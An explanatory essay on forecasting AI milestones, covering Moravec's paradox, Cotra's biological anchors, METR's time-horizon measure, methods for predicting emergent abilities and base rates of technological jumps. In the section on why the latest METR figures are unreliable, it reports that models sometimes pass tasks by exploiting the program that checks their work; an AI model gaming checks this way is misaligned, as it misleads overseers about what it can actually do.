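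According to Erdil, a skill's evolutionary age is a useful guide only if the skill also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that evolution kept improving it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Evolution had little pressure to improve communication, because being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

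On this account, 10,000 hours of practice is a fair measure of the work behind an evolutionarily recent skill such as Go, but too low for an old one such as handling tools. For an old skill, a machine also has to make up for the work evolution has already done in humans, with better algorithms or much more data. Nobody has worked out how large this correction should be in FLOP, so the account can suggest the order in which AI will master skills but not the dates.

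Erdil suggests a rough way to tell how much evolution has refined a skill, which is to compare typical and top performers who have had the same amount of training. People end up with similar abilities in the skills evolution has refined most, and these skills look easy because nearly everyone has them. A large gap suggests that evolution has refined the skill less, and is therefore a sign that AI will master it relatively early. He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, some forms of art and parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

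Skill at Go varies very widely between players, so this test correctly places Go among the easier tasks for AI. But chess skill also varies widely and is also recent, and computers mastered chess 19 years earlier. The paradox can't explain that gap, and someone forecasting the Go result needed to predict that kind of difference.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox's claim that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other. Researchers instead look at the tasks they find interesting, and that selection alone can create the pattern.

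Some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and AI, and nobody bothers to study them. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. Suppose 100 tasks divide evenly among the four combinations, so that a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. If researchers ignore the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the other 50 will all fit the paradox that what is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

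The newsletter also doubts the evolutionary explanation. A machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities it depends on. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, but failed in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense.

Computer vision is the newsletter's best example against Moravec's paradox. People used to cite it as a typical hard problem for AI, until object recognition improved sharply in 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that advance were largely in place before Moravec's book appeared, but researchers hadn't yet run them on GPUs. Anyone who relies on the paradox to rule out a similar jump in robotics could be just as wrong. The newsletter recommends adapting to new technology instead of trying to predict it.

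The selection argument weakens Erdil's version less than the popular one, which holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Erdil thinks that tasks that are harder for people would also tend to be harder for machines if evolution hadn't refined some skills more than others. His argument also covers only tasks that the brain can do, which mostly excludes predicting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts. But he offers no systematic test either, and he calls his picture speculative.

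Vision is a more serious problem for Erdil's theory. It is one of the oldest and most valuable skills, while language is recent, so by his reasoning fluent conversation should have come before object recognition. But AI made its leap in recognising objects about a decade before ChatGPT. Erdil can answer that developers had a large supply of labelled pictures, since his theory considers data as well as evolution. But because these two causes can support opposite predictions, the theory can explain many results after the event, and its predictions mean little unless somebody says beforehand how much each cause counts.

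*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests instead that how easy a task is for AI depends on how quickly and accurately a system can find out whether it was right. A program can play millions of games of chess or Go and learn the result of each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, reliable verdict on every one. This explains Go at least as well as evolution does, but it doesn't help predict a date either, since the result of a game was as easy to check in 1997 as in 2016.

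The two explanations lead to different forecasts for work such as running a company, where skill is recent and varies widely but feedback is slow. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of this work relatively early, although he also expects a shortage of data to hold AI back. The feedback explanation suggests it will take longer.

A fairer test would draw tasks at random from a list that AI researchers hadn't compiled, such as a catalogue of occupations. Judges who didn't know how well AI performed would rate each task for its evolutionary age, the spread of human ability, the available data and the speed of feedback. Other people would then record which tasks AI mastered first. The 32 milestones in Grace's surveys would be convenient to use, but they could have the same selection problem because people who study AI picked them.

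## How have dates derived from cognitive-work estimates turned out?

Unlike the practice-based calculation for Go, two newer attempts to derive a date from an amount of thinking were made without hindsight, and enough time has passed to check parts of both. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with roughly human abilities, and when a developer could afford it. Since 2025 METR has rated AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people, and forecasters have extended the trend in those ratings into the future.

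### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's subject was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model reaches a date in five steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Forecast how much computation a dollar will buy.
3. Forecast how much a developer will spend on one training run.
4. Forecast algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
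5. Find the year in which the affordable computation, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, reaches the requirement.

The product in the last step is called effective compute. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

years to wait = log₁₀(required / available) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

This calculation divides a gap by the rate at which it is closing to get a date, as a forecast from Elo ratings does, but it measures the gap in orders of magnitude instead of rating points.

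Cotra estimated the requirement from biology. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the model with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four starting points: the computation done over the whole of evolution, the computation done in one human lifetime, the computing power of the brain, and the amount of information in the genome. All four depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. For the brain's computing power, Cotra also had to decide how far ahead the system must learn to plan. She worked out versions for seconds, weeks and years; planning further ahead takes more computation to train. She then gave each possibility a weight and combined them.

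In the model, the probability that the necessary computation would be affordable reached about 46% by 2050 and 50% in the early 2050s. Cotra's own median, which took other considerations into account, was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

### Why the date was too late

In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data for the years after 2020. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

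Crox split the actual growth into two parts. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Her assumed total growth, which by coincidence was also 3.6-fold a year, therefore implies that computation would grow about 2.8-fold (3.6 divided by 1.3), a much more accurate forecast than the one for algorithms. She forecast prices and spending well but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

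Alexander estimates that the requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude more training compute than the AI of 2020 used. OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the requirement was about 10^35 FLOP. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap if one or both errors are corrected.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
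|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 | 22 |
| Computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the assumed growth rate gives 2042 and the actual rate gives 2032. The 2042 date is earlier than Cotra's because this calculation simplifies her model by keeping growth constant, whereas hers slowed in later decades. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude.

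Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of the 2012 network AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the computation required had halved about every 16 months. She also drew on Paul Christiano's summary of Grace's study of six fields, which suggested a halving every 13 to 36 months.

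Cotra then assumed slower progress than her main source implied. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure how much computation a transformative system needs. She also thought progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. The source's halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed 32 months, or 1.3-fold, and the actual figure was seven or eight months, or 3.0-fold. By this measure, less than a third of the error came from her adjustment, and the rest was already in the source. Even the fastest rate in Christiano's summary is only 1.9-fold a year.

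Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible savings, and hard ones. Go fits this explanation, because KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation used by a replication of AlphaZero that was at most about three years older, so efficiency improved more than threefold a year. A forecaster therefore can't safely apply one task's rate of progress to another.

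The rate may also change because AI systems now help with the research. Tom Davidson added this effect to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence for the effect. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), is that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

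Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

### Was the required computation right?

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the result was 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the model was sound and one input was bad, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But this only compares the model with current opinion. The date could not yet be checked against events in late 2026, because AI of the kind Cotra described had not arrived.

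Critics can also reply that predicting the growth of computing was easier than estimating how much computation a transformative system needs. Better data on prices and algorithms don't show whether Cotra got that estimate right. The next table shows how much the forecast date depends on it, again counting from GPT-3.

| Requirement, in FLOP with the methods of 2020 | Wait from 2020 at 3.6-fold a year | Wait from 2020 at 10.7-fold a year |
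|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 13 years | 7 years |
| 10^35 | 22 years | 12 years |
| 10^40 | 31 years | 17 years |
| 10^45 | 40 years | 21 years |

At the faster growth rate, a tenfold error in the required compute moves the date by only about a year, which is why Alexander doesn't think the choice of anchor mattered much. He believes the planning horizons of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least a factor of ten, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks serious self-improvement needs a horizon of weeks to months. That would be a small error on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. But the anchors differ by far more than a factor of ten. Alexander's figure for the evolution anchor is 10^45 FLOP, which would delay the date by nearly ten years even with fast growth.

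The lowest values for the computation needed to build transformative AI can already be ruled out. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute rose from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^29 in 2026. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a human lifetime of computation is about 10^24 FLOP, which developers passed within a year or two of GPT-3 without building a transformative system. The requirement must be higher than 10^29 FLOP, unless something other than computation is missing, but nothing observed so far shows whether it is 10^30 or 10^40.

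Alexander also argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans over hours to days. This shows that the average doesn't depend on the strangest anchors, but not that it is right. Averaging estimates reduces the error if they scatter around the true value, but there is little reason to think that the computation done by prehistoric worms is an estimate of how much an AI developer needs.

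Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that more effort doesn't always bring a smooth gain in efficiency. For example, nobody could have built a practical aeroplane in 1900 by spending more, though it was possible in 1920. He also thought that if existing methods would not reach the milestone until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method first, so he expected an earlier date than Cotra's whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly.

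Alexander says Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but that no new approach had overturned Cotra's model by 2026. The clearest candidate is the reasoning models of 2024, which he considers a modest change. Yudkowsky has a better case here than Alexander allows, because Cotra's model counts only training compute and leaves out the possibility of improving performance with more inference compute. Still, the error Crox found was in a quantity Cotra had included, so explaining it doesn't require a new approach.

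The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, pointed out that it used single numbers rather than ranges for the halving times for price and algorithms. If Cotra had varied only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the wait for twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from 22 to 13 years.

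Experienced forecasters did no better with Cotra's model. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also predicted prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar reports that the model, with the superforecasters' medians as inputs, gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100. By 2023, some of the tournament's forecasts for 2024 already looked wrong, although they were newer than Cotra's and covered a shorter period.

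Cotra's model could not have dated the Go result, because it has one threshold for general ability and does not show which skills come earlier. Training the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui took about 15 orders of magnitude less computation than 10^35 FLOP. A forecaster could replace the general threshold with one for Go, but that would mean repeating the calculation from hours of practice.

### How METR measures a time horizon

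METR, which Cotra joined after her report, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person needs for it, which avoids the need to estimate what the brain computes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. This is different from how long the model can work on its own, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

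*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now. The tasks are self-contained and come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled people, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can with about the same instructions and tools as the AI.

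METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another takes four, its length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

The model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

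probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 for any b. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. So its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Readers can easily misread a forecast by a factor of four if it doesn't give the success rate.

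### From minutes to hours

The next table gives 50% time horizons for some leading models. The first four values come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January with more long tasks than the previous edition. In March METR corrected an error, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
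|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend begins. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with possible acceleration from 2024. Using the January figures, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

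These rates imply very different dates if we start from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026 and count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Revising the set of tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. In the January edition, METR revised its estimates for 14 of 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This widened the gap between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, depending on the version of GPT-4.

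In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 led on this measure at about five hours, Cotra predicted that the leader would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extrapolating the older trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was accelerating. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ten more months of growth from 12 hours would give 32 hours if the measure doubled every seven months, and about 130 if it doubled every 89 days.

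### Why the latest figures are unreliable

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the task length at which its success would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data. For Opus 4.6, the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. That equals nearly a year of progress if the doubling time is 89 days, or two years if it is 196 days. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

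Cheating also complicates the measurement, because a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the program that checks its work instead of doing the task. METR searches for such attempts with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. When there are few long tasks, these decisions can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at eight-hour tasks and passes 36 of them, 12 by cheating. On a curve with b = 1, counting all the passes gives a horizon of 12 hours. Dropping the 12 cheating attempts gives 8 hours, and counting them as failures gives 5.3.

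Errors in the human times affect dates less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves a date by three and a half to eight months. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

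Human task time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Professional ranks in Go had a similar problem, since a step up in rank was a smaller gain in skill than it seemed. The unevenness may have exaggerated progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the rapid growth since then, because later models were already past the range where difficulty barely rises with task length.

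METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

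### What human time leaves out

The time for a task excludes the years a person spent learning to do it. It also doesn't reflect knowledge of the particular job, because METR's contractors come to each task with little background, like new employees, and so take longer than someone who knows the project. Naam cites an estimate that they can take up to ten times as long. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

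Two tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its measured horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between fields are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

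Real work is messier than the tasks in the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

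Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks. Extending METR's benchmark trend would give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated one.

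OpenAI's figures fit METR's trend better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds rose about threefold to three and a half times. On a curve with b = 1, the horizon grows in proportion to the odds, so it would have doubled every four to five months. Both results can be true if agents improved on long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. In that case, the benchmark gives a horizon much too high for real work but may still be a fair guide to how fast the 50% horizon grows.

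A single figure for research would hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Human time also doesn't measure how hard it is to tell whether the work is good. A person might choose a research direction in an afternoon, but it can take years to learn whether the choice was right. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check.

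METR's measure would have failed badly for Go. Each player in Seoul had two hours of thinking time, and language models didn't reach a two-hour horizon until 2025, nine years after AlphaGo won. The time for a single move is no better a guide, since programs had been making moves at that pace for decades. A beginner and Lee Sedol can both finish a game in two hours, so the length of a game doesn't measure skill. Forecasters needed a measure of the quality of play, which Elo ratings already provided.

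## What would improve forecasts of sudden jumps?

Elo ratings showed how much Go programs still had to improve, but not whether a large company would start working on Go, or whether a new method would work if one did. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle this uncertainty, including splitting a forecast into parts and asking AI systems to make one. Some critics would rather put the effort into adapting to AI.

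### Forecasts that depend on the size of the effort

Brundage wanted forecasters to regularly estimate a range of progress for each level of effort, data and hardware. He also suggested keeping separate records for small and large projects, judged by their resources. In 2014, the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen would have led the small-project record, and the large-project record would have been empty. To guess what a large project could achieve, forecasters would have had to look at other fields. Brundage compared the effort behind AlphaGo with the effort behind Deep Blue and behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program.

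A forecaster can then calculate the chance of a milestone from three estimates:

chance = (chance a large company tries × chance it succeeds) + (chance none tries × chance of success without one)

Suppose that in mid-2014 a forecaster wanted to estimate the chance that a computer would beat a top Go professional by March 2016. The forecaster might give a 30% chance that a large company tries, a 40% chance of success if one does, and a 2% chance if none does. These estimates, like those in the table, are invented. The total is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 13%. The table varies the first two estimates and keeps the 2%.

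| Chance that a large company tries | Total if it has a 20% chance of success | Total if it has a 40% chance | Total if it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 30% | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 60% | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

A total of 13% is barely higher than the 12% that Rémi Coulom's guess of ten years would imply. The split helps more when news arrives. A forecaster who learned early in 2015 that DeepMind was working on Go could have immediately raised the estimate from 13% to nearly 40%, adjusted for the time already passed.

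The method needs a record of how large projects have done, and most milestones have had few such projects. In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggested a simple trial in which forecasters would predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, from the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have tried conditional forecasts with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5%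 and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. A better-than-human score on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have given them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

Answers like these show which evaluation is worth building. They also allow a check for consistency. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% if the month-long result occurs can't consistently put the chance of that result above 8/18, or 44%.

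No evaluation result settled the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about what faster progress would lead to. The experts gave a median probability of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR considers these results only suggestive, because the groups were small and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently.

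### Early signs from smaller models

If every existing language model does no better than chance on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created one by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models a little further, here on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a lower level of general ability than models given only a few examples in their instructions, and training on more examples lowers that level further.

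The method has four steps:

1. Take saved versions of a small model from different stages of its training, and fine-tune each one on several amounts of data.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss (the model's error in predicting text) at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve to the way this threshold moves as the amount of data changes.
4. Extend the curve back to the handful of examples that a model would normally see in its instructions.

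Two formulas describe the fit:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss, E is the threshold, B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope of the rise in score once loss falls below E. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the researchers estimate k, α and C from the data. Any model whose loss is above E scores B, however close its loss is to E.

Snell and colleagues fitted these curves to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early the method still worked.

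The next table gives the results as multiples of training compute and converts them into time. The conversion uses the growth rates John Crox found for the years after 2020, which were 3.6-fold a year for the largest training runs and 10.7-fold a year for effective compute.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the prediction worked | Warning at 3.6-fold a year | Warning at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
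| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times the compute | 14 months | 7 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months | 3 months |

The method therefore gives three months to a little over a year of warning. Snell and colleagues contrast this with a 1,000-fold range OpenAI reported for predicting scores on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

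An error of 0.1 nats can also be large. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost zero. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. That corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters. They could not check the prediction because no larger model trained on the same data was available.

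The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also leaves this question open. The researchers warn that the method may fail for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for early signs of a model's abilities without fine-tuning it. They give the model an expert's written solution and record how highly it ranked each word, or part of a word, that the expert chose. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still recognise the crucial steps. The researchers compute 80 measures from these rankings and combine the most useful ones.

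When they ranked 18 models on reasoning benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. They also predicted scores later in a training run from its early stages, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods. For a 90-day run at constant speed, that means forecasting the final score on day five. This is useful to the company training the model, but gives everyone else only weeks of notice.

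A different approach starts from very low success rates. According to *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, the chance p of getting N words or symbols right in a row follows a simple rule as the model's size S grows:

−log p is proportional to N × S^(−α)

Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and one ten times as large succeeds on 2%. The rule then predicts a success rate of 11% after another tenfold increase in size and 29% after a second. But a forecaster needs thousands of attempts to measure a rate of 0.1%, and the rule assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others.

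Chance limits all these methods. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares small language models from the Pythia family, using ten versions of each size that started from different random numbers. The same ability appeared at different points in training, and never appeared in some of the smallest models. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. The researchers defined an ability by a single test question, which probably makes the timing look more erratic than it would on a full benchmark. Even so, a forecast for a particular model should give a range.

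These methods predict what a larger or longer-trained version of an existing model will do, so they would have helped little with Go in 2014, before AlphaGo's method existed.

### How often do technologies jump?

Even when a method has not been invented yet, a forecaster can at least ask how often technologies have jumped in the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* identifies ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraphs and the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 that broke the altitude record.

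Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one jump of this size. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or one every thousand years. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that were likely to have jumps.

The kind of measure matters too. Sixteen trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, produced 73 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more. Six trends in how well a product does its job produced only two, neither as large as 100 years. A chess rating or a benchmark score is more like the second kind, so the rate of jumps across all trends may be too high for AI, though six trends are too few to be sure.

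*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from Wikipedia articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. He assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of those as large and clear, which makes four in 50, or roughly 10%. The technologies that jumped took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1% for one about which nothing else is known.

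For AI, he raised these figures to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which gives 0.6% a year overall. He based the adjustment on his forecasting experience and expected that more thought might change it substantially. One commenter pointed out that AI might count as a broad field containing many technologies. At least one jump would then be much more likely, but that jump might not matter much.

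Another commenter calculated that a secret project costing 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computation. If computation grew 3.6-fold a year, the project would have been about seven years ahead. When a trend rises this fast, even an enormous leap equals only a few years of progress, so a count of ten-year or hundred-year jumps will miss most of the surprises that matter in AI.

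AlphaGo's unadjusted jump, for example, was between four and five years, too small for AI Impacts to report. The record for chess would have been a better guide, since its largest jump between 1984 and 2018 was four years, in 2008. One such jump in 34 years is about 3% a year. In 2014, that rate would have justified only a small chance of a sudden four-year jump in Go, and such a jump would have moved a forecast of 2024 to 2020.

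A forecaster can include such jumps in a probability distribution. In an example with invented numbers, a milestone is eight years away on the current trend, and each year has a 5% chance of a jump worth five years of progress.

| Years from now | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 8 | 100% |

Reporting only the most likely date, eight years away, would leave out the 30% chance of an earlier arrival. A full forecast would also account for uncertainty in the trend, which would spread out the last step and add a chance of delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Monte Carlo simulation for this purpose. A computer would generate thousands of possible futures, some with jumps, and count how many reach the milestone by each date.

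### Regular scores and better questions

One milestone isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster's probability distribution was good. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts what research would most help AI forecasting. They used the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then rate those answers. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings.

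On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the importance of learning how best to validate forecasts at 4.62, and of learning how forecasts can inform decisions at 4.54. Among methods, they rated combinations of statistics and judgment highest, at 4.52. Extrapolation got 4.07, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Only six to eight people rated each method, so small differences aren't meaningful.

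The low rating for tournaments fits badly with the high rating for validation, because tournaments produce the scored forecasts that validation needs. The experts may have doubted that tournaments give good answers about the distant future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could cite chess as a success for statistical methods. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997.

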